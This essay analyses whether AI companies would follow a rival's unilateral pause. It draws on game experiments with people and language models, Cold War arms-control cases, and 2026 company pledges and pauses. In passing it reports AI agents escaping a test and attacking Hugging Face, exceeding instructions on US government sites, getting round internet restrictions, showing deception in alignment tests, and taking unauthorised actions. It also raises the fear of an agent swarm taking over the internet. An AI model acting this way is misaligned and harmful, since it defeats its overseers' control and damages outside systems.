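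The rival's last move predicted people's choices best. When the race was level and a player had just played safe, the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next were more than 80 percent higher if the rival had just chosen it. This association, found in data from 338 people, doesn't prove that one unsafe move caused another, because an earlier choice can influence both players' later ones. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

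*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported how language models played the same game, with the same prize and risks. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. Of the seven models compared with people, GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

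Similar averages could hide quite different behaviour. The rival's previous move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight in a statistical model of people's choices, compared with 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so it seems to have responded more to the risk than to its rival.

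It isn't clear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that asked a model whether to follow a stop might therefore get whatever answer its instructions favoured.

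Neither experiment let a player stop permanently and be seen to do so. A player who chose safe development kept moving forward and could return to unsafe development in the next round. The rival saw the choice only after making its own. A setback also hurt only one company, whereas the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model ruins both. These experiments are better evidence on whether rivals copy each other's risk-taking than on whether they would follow each other out of a race. An experiment to test whether they would follow would be easy to design. It would let a player leave the race for good, show this to the rival after a delay, and end both players' earnings if disaster struck first.

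### Osgood's procedure

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the superpowers to begin disarming without first agreeing to. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

One side first announces that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps. It then chooses a small first step that gives something up but leaves it able to defend itself and to retaliate against a nuclear attack. It says in advance what it will do and when, and invites the other side to respond in some way, but does not make its own step conditional on a response. It carries out the step on the day it named, in a way that others can check.

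If the other side doesn't respond, the first side keeps taking small steps for a while, preferably in different fields, because a suspicious opponent may need to see several before it believes any of them. If the other side responds, the next steps can be larger. If it tries to take advantage, the first side resists just enough to restore the earlier position, then returns to the plan.

Osgood's procedure limits the loss from an unanswered first move, much as the right to resume does in a trial pause. It is also meant to build trust by giving the other side a record of promises kept. Its weakness is that an insincere government could also take a small step without losing much.

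### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was suspending nuclear tests but would feel free to resume if the United States and Britain continued theirs. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. The Americans went ahead and carried out 77 tests that year, more than in any previous year.

The United States took nearly five months to respond to the Soviet halt in nuclear testing. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could police a ban. On 22 August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks were due to begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. By the end of September the Soviet Union was testing again. Both sides hurried to finish their tests before the October date, but the Soviet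 Union also tested on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower kept US testing suspended anyway, and for nearly three years neither the superpowers nor Britain tested a nuclear weapon.

This was only partly a case of stopping first. The Soviets resumed testing before the Americans stopped. The stop that held began on a date common to both, though testing ran slightly past it, as the joint-stop model predicts. Public alarm about fallout in many countries also put pressure on each government to stop, whatever the other did. Both had plenty of new test results to study, so a pause set them back less than usual.

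Each side could detect the other's tests in the atmosphere, but small underground explosions were harder to identify. What counted as a test was also open to interpretation. During the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, carried out about 35 nuclear experiments that released so little energy that the government didn't count them as tests.

Preparations were even harder to see. In July 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that testing would resume that autumn. The Soviet Union announced the decision publicly at the end of August and set off its first explosion on 1 September. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later. Moscow said it had resumed because of the superpowers' crisis over Berlin and because France, which had never joined the moratorium, had tested four bombs.

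### The renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. He also backed a British proposal for a treaty. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover chemical weapons too, but after 16 months it agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and both superpowers signed.

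In the early 1970s the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. For years, stopping first still looked like a success. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

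The Soviet Union could see that the Americans were destroying stocks and converting buildings, but it couldn't easily rule out secret work elsewhere. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. The treaty had no inspections, so each side had to guess whether the other was complying.

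Nixon had reasons to give up biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. His advisers doubted that the weapons were of much military use to a country with nuclear ones, and feared that poorer countries might copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The government also faced criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The United States therefore lost little by stopping, even though the Soviet Union secretly continued its program for two decades.

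### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The moratorium was to last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The United States didn't join, but Gorbachev still extended the moratorium several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, nearly 19 months after it had stopped.

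The Americans could monitor this stop unusually well. Seismometers outside the Soviet Union could detect all but the smallest underground tests, and in 1986 the Soviet Union also let scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration still said that a ban would be too hard to verify, and that the Soviet Union had stopped just after finishing a series of tests. But it also said that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and better monitoring couldn't have removed that objection.

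The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests had some effect on American politics. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to ban most American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing, but Congress dropped the measure before a summit that October. The superpowers began new talks on limiting tests in November 1987. It is hard to say how much the moratorium contributed, since relations were improving for other reasons and many in Congress already wanted a test ban.

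Gorbachev had little reason to expect the Reagan administration to follow, because it had abandoned talks on a complete test ban in 1982. The moratorium may still have made sense. It delayed Soviet weapons development somewhat but left the existing arsenal untouched, and it appealed to the Western public.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert and asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev responded eight days later with cuts that matched many of Bush's. He added a one-year halt to nuclear testing, and this time the United States eventually followed, with Congress imposing a moratorium in 1992. The country hasn't carried out a nuclear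 explosion since.

Bush and Gorbachev didn't arrange inspections for these cuts, although their governments already inspected each other's missiles under an earlier treaty. As a result, neither side could confirm that the other was destroying the warheads it had promised to destroy. American officials have since accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. Gorbachev's quick response therefore shows that he was willing to make the promises, but it doesn't show that Russia kept them all.

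Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across several republics. Both governments urgently wanted those weapons back under secure control. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance in Eastern Europe, had dissolved in July, which left the United States with little use for nuclear artillery in Germany. Bush would probably have wanted to withdraw many of its weapons there even if the Soviets had not responded.

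### Why some moves got an answer

Better detection didn't bring a quicker response in these cases. The United States could see the Soviet test moratorium of 1985 about as clearly as one government can see another's restraint, but didn't join it. In 1991 neither side could check that the other was destroying warheads as promised, yet the response to the first move came in eight days. In both cases the other government learned of the first move at once, so the responses differed because of what that government wanted.

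Detection mattered more for whether the restraint shown in return was real. The Soviet biological programme is an example of false news, which Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out. The end of the first test moratorium exposed another gap, because the United States knew about the Soviet tests as soon as they began, but the Soviet Union had already had weeks to prepare. AI firms would face both problems.

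The other side's interests explain the responses better. In 1991 both governments wanted to secure the same weapons. In 1985 the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing, which made it a never-stopper for as long as it held that view. In both cases the interests were visible beforehand, in the alarm after the coup attempt and in Reagan's withdrawal from the test ban talks, whereas it would be circular to infer how much trust there was from whether a response came.

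In all four cases, the side that moved first gave up little. The Soviet Union stopped testing just after a series of tests in 1958, and by the American account it did so again in 1985. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers thought he could do without, and Bush gave up many that had lost their purpose. In the model's terms, the loss from an unanswered stop was small, so even a modest chance of a response would have justified the first move. But restraint is easier to dismiss when it involves giving up little, as the reactions of Alibek's colleagues and the Reagan administration suggest.

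None of the four was a full trial of GRIT. The 1991 initiatives came closest to Osgood's procedure, with public steps, an open invitation and further cuts on both sides early in 1992. Gorbachev's moratorium followed Osgood's advice to persist without a response, but Gorbachev repeated one step, where Osgood would have taken a variety of steps.

Four well-known cases also can't show how often restraint is returned. Leaders are more likely to hold back when they expect a response or have little to lose, so their attempts will tend to turn out better than a stop at a random time would. Historians are also more likely to remember a bold gesture than a minor one that nobody noticed. In June 1963, President Kennedy said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others didn't, and within two months the superpowers and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. Adding that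 case would make GRIT look better, but it might look worse if forgotten gestures were counted too.

The cases also come from one pair of governments, which had spied on each other and negotiated for decades. Their arsenals kept most of their value while new development stopped, so the Soviet Union could go nearly 19 months without a nuclear test and still deter an attack. An AI company that stopped for 19 months while its rivals continued would probably lose its place at the frontier.

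## What AI firms have promised and done

AI companies' delays have so far lasted weeks, never 19 months. Some companies delayed without waiting for others to do the same, which is a small version of stopping first. Companies have also made conditional pledges and proposed that everyone slow down together.

| Date | Company | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI | Would stop competing with a careful rival close to success | Conditional pledge |
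| September 2023 | Anthropic | Would pause if its safeguards fell behind | Pledge to stop alone |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May loosen safeguards if a rival releases a risky system | Conditional, towards less restraint |
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Chief executives would favour a pause that everyone joined | Preference for stopping together |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Would delay if it led the race and saw a significant risk | Conditional pledge |
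| August 2026 | OpenAI | Halts some training | Delay made first |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Calls on the industry to slow down | Proposal to slow together |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Halts training of its top models and shelves one | Delay made first |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Puts off training its next model | Delay made first |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Suggests shared limits on superintelligence | Proposal to slow together |

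### Promises up to early 2026

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of being close. If OpenAI kept this promise, the race would end in something like a merger. But a rival can't rely on it, because OpenAI decides who is careful enough and close enough, and it has never publicly named a project that qualifies. OpenAI also seems to view competition more favorably now. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, credit commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026.

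Anthropic made a stronger promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up, whatever other companies did. A year later it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the American government to act.

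In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. If a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

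Both provisions rest on the argument that a disaster would strike either way. They make a company's caution depend on its rivals, but in an unhelpful way, because one careless release could lead to others. In principle, the prospect of rivals loosening their safeguards might deter the careless company, much as the threat of renewed racing does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. But the threat is weak, because OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the careless company's.

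Neither Demis Hassabis nor Dario Amodei committed to anything in their remarks at Davos in January 2026. Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question, and neither man followed up with a date or terms. Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work it out.

A month later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. Its new policy separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It added that tests of dangerous abilities were giving ambiguous results, that the US government had little interest in regulation, and that no company could easily meet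 the strictest safeguards on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Requiring the lead makes sense if only the most advanced models are dangerous, but it also gives a company an easier excuse not to stop. Two companies that are nearly level could each decide that the other is ahead.

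### OpenAI's August halt

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next model, and that it was pausing work on the model, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). Critical is the top risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

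On 18 August OpenAI gave more detail about what it had halted, disclosing a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the models it was about to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The company used the time to tighten its research environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face attack and the early results on Astra as the company's reasons.

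According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI paused some training without waiting for other companies to do the same, but a company with no competitors might also have paused after losing control of its own software. Other companies could therefore learn from the pause that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but not much about how it would behave if one of them stopped.

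### Amodei's call and the replies

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to slow down for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also thought a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. He urged every leading company to act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

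So by Amodei's own account, OpenAI's accident, rather than its pause, moved him. This is some evidence that news about the danger can persuade a rival where an example of restraint might not.

Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only one of them alone. The company would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The other steps were to coordinate among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman replied similarly, backing safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and saying that pacing was not the same as stopping, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Elon Musk also responded favourably.

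None of those who praised the essay announced a delay at the time. Within a week, their praise became evidence in the antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down, which gave executives a reason to be more careful about further statements.

### OpenAI pauses again

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites over the summer. Hours later it halted training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company also paused evaluation of these models and their use of tools. An agent in a training run had got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

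OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Condon counted this as the company's second halt in three months. It was broader than the August halt because it covered use of the top models as well as training, but OpenAI could still work on less capable models.

Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

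In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, withholding a finished system would reduce OpenAI's income without making anyone safer. In practice, selling a deceptive agent to millions of people would carry its own risks. Customers could see that OpenAI's model hadn't arrived, so the decision to withhold it is also good evidence that the company will give up some revenue for safety, but not that it slowed its research.

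### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that make up the finished model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

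The rest of Anthropic's research and development continued, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes, and its current models stayed on sale. But the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. They came from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, the teams that push capabilities forward, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). The group included several senior team leaders, and dozens of other staff had moved in earlier months, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). Anthropic also said that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems and had begun to check how major new algorithms affect alignment before training with them.

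This delay resembles the pause that Geoffrey Irving recommended, except that its length depends on Anthropic's progress with safety, not on whether others follow. If OpenAI had halted everything on 1 December, Anthropic could still have started pretraining in January without breaking its promise. Anthropic is therefore not offering rivals a deal, though its example might influence them.

Amodei announced a second measure that drew less attention. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company calls this an experiment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other companies to delay too.

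### What six weeks amounts to

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the typical gap between the American companies is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Six weeks is also about a fifth of the average American lead over China, and at the recent pace, Epoch AI's index rises 1.6 points in that time.

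Those comparisons assume that progress stops for the whole six weeks, but at Anthropic it didn't. The AI Futures Project therefore estimates the delay to dangerous capabilities at two or three days, though Lifland thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. The same modelling suggests that the 14-day wait could cause a much longer delay if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Full automation of that research would then come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

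Anthropic has also been speeding up. After reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated earlier in November that its models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year before. A company moving at twice its old speed could halt for six weeks and still make about 77 percent more progress in the coming year than in the last one. Anthropic can therefore truthfully say that it has slowed down relative to what it might have done, even though outsiders see it moving faster than before.

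In the running example, a complete stop of six weeks that no rival followed would cost the company a little over three weeks of current profit, or a little under four in the milder race. Anthropic's narrower delay should cost less. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, says OpenAI had already been forced to slow down by a similar amount in the autumn because of its safety problems. If so, Anthropic lost little of its position relative to its closest competitor.

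### How an outsider could tell

Outsiders have had to rely on the company's own account of most of these steps. OpenAI announced its own halts and decided for itself when it had enough safeguards to resume. A rival could see that a model had not been released, but not whether a training run had stopped in August or how long one had stopped in September.

Anthropic's delay raises a different difficulty, because pretraining doesn't run all the time. Another commenter on the same post, Archimedes, asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some new models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. To rule that out, someone would need to see what Anthropic had planned for November before it decided to wait, and how it then used its chips. A third commenter, Jacob Young, replies that Amodei had spoken so publicly that a whistleblower would come forward if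 the company were racing in secret. That gives some protection against an outright lie, but less against Anthropic describing its ordinary schedule as a delay.

The embedded evaluators could do better. In his September essay, Amodei called their access the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable, and he reports that Anthropic had begun working with some by November. In January, they could check whether pretraining had waited and whether staff had moved. How useful these checks are to a rival deciding what to do depends on what the evaluators may tell outsiders, and how soon. If they reported every three months, a rival would be left guessing for longer than the delay lasts.

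### Did anyone follow?

Altman and Brockman published their essay on the day that Amodei announced his delay, but OpenAI had evidently been working towards the essay for some time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward its main idea the week before. Altman had also asked the United Nations Security Council for shared standards in September.

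The essay also announced no new delay. Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so nobody could yet accept their proposal to slow down together.

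OpenAI said it halted training in September because its own agents had misbehaved. The halt came two weeks after Amodei's first essay, so it too might look like a reply, but OpenAI had already halted training in August for much the same reasons, before Amodei wrote anything. Anthropic also paused some training in 2026 after Claude took unauthorised actions. Companies that respond separately to similar accidents will often slow down at around the same time.

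Anthropic's November delay is harder to classify. It came two months after OpenAI's broadest halt, and no accident forced it, but Amodei attributed it to Anthropic's own standards and did not cite OpenAI's restraint as a reason. As of early December, no rival is known to have delayed a training run because Anthropic did, so nothing in 2026 clearly counts as reciprocation.

There are two reasons not to make too much of that. The first is legal. A company that delayed a model because its competitor had done so would be unwise to admit it while customers were suing over an alleged pact. It would give a reason of its own, as all the companies have. The stated reasons are therefore weaker evidence than they would have been a year earlier.

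The other is time. Suppose a rival willing to follow would take three months on average to become convinced of a stop. There is a 93 percent chance that it would still have done nothing after one week, so a week of silence should lower trust in it by only about 7 percent. Six weeks of silence would lower trust by 37 percent. These figures assume that the stop warrants a response, and a six-week delay in one stage of training may not.

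### Who would gain from a slowdown

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of Amodei's plan, says it matters that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. He writes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just reported two profitable quarters in a row, and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the people who profit from the race set its pace.

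The two companies' proposals seem to suit their positions, though that doesn't make them wrong. Anthropic asked for a slower pace, which would favor the leader because the companies would stay in the same order if they all slowed equally. OpenAI asked for a ceiling, which would help a company that has lost its lead to catch up. The match isn't perfect, because Amodei would also let governments block models that reached certain capabilities without better safety, and that rule would bind the leader first.

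Amodei writes that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture regulators, and answers that it has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. OpenAI similarly says it paused in September "at a real competitive cost", and therefore argues for shared rules so that cautious companies aren't left behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is only partly persuaded. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses by doing so and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate its choice in ways outsiders can't see.

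Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the November delay was announced, 11 days after the company raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. In the model, a complete six-week stop that no rival followed would instead lower a company's value, by about 5 percent in the running example and 1 percent in the milder race. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it counts against the common claim that shareholders would punish any sign of restraint.

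If caution attracts customers, staff and investors, a company may delay a model without considering the race. That would be good for safety while it lasted, and it is roughly what Amodei means by a race to the top. Mowshowitz doubts that this goes far enough, because he thinks even the best practices in that race are "woefully inadequate". The same incentives could also fail when a longer stop was needed, since investors who liked a six-week delay might be alarmed if it lasted six months.

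### What rivals can infer

A never-stopper could have done almost everything in the table. It could praise a rival's essay, halt training after its own agents got loose, and put off a run until its security was better. If nine in ten willing companies and eight in ten never-stoppers would have endorsed Amodei's call, an endorsement should raise trust by an eighth. In the running example with a two-year delay, a company that started with trust of 0.09 would need eight such independent endorsements before it would stop first. The public statements come from the same few executives, who all read each other's, so they are far from independent.

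The halts are somewhat more informative because they show that managers at both companies can interrupt work on their best models when they are worried enough, which was not obvious beforehand. A company that could never do this would be a never-stopper whatever it believed. But OpenAI halted in response to danger inside OpenAI, and a rival needs to know what OpenAI would do if it saw another company halt.

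Kaplan's explanation for dropping the promise to pause alone is also ambiguous. A company that would never stop might give it, and so might one that would gladly follow but doesn't trust its rivals enough to lead. Many people in the Valencia experiment were of the second kind. In RogerDearnaley's example of how a worried company could reason this way, AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it and a 60 percent chance if a rival does, so stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. By the earlier rule for a careful company, Anthropic should then hold back only if it thought the rival was more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

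Both companies have made one promise that doesn't depend on rivals. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that every leading company should be willing to commit to this. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, these promises go further than Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict, since a company in that model loses by stopping alone however great the danger. A change of mind by the company's leaders would trigger them, and nobody outside can check for that. Such a promise would be more useful to a rival if it listed the test results that would trigger it.

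Amodei's statements also don't fit neatly into either type. He opposes an American pause without China but would support one that included China. If he means both, Anthropic might continue after OpenAI stopped but stop if everyone did. OpenAI would then see Anthropic as a never-stopper when deciding by itself whether to stop first, while a government trying to arrange a global halt would see it as a willing participant.
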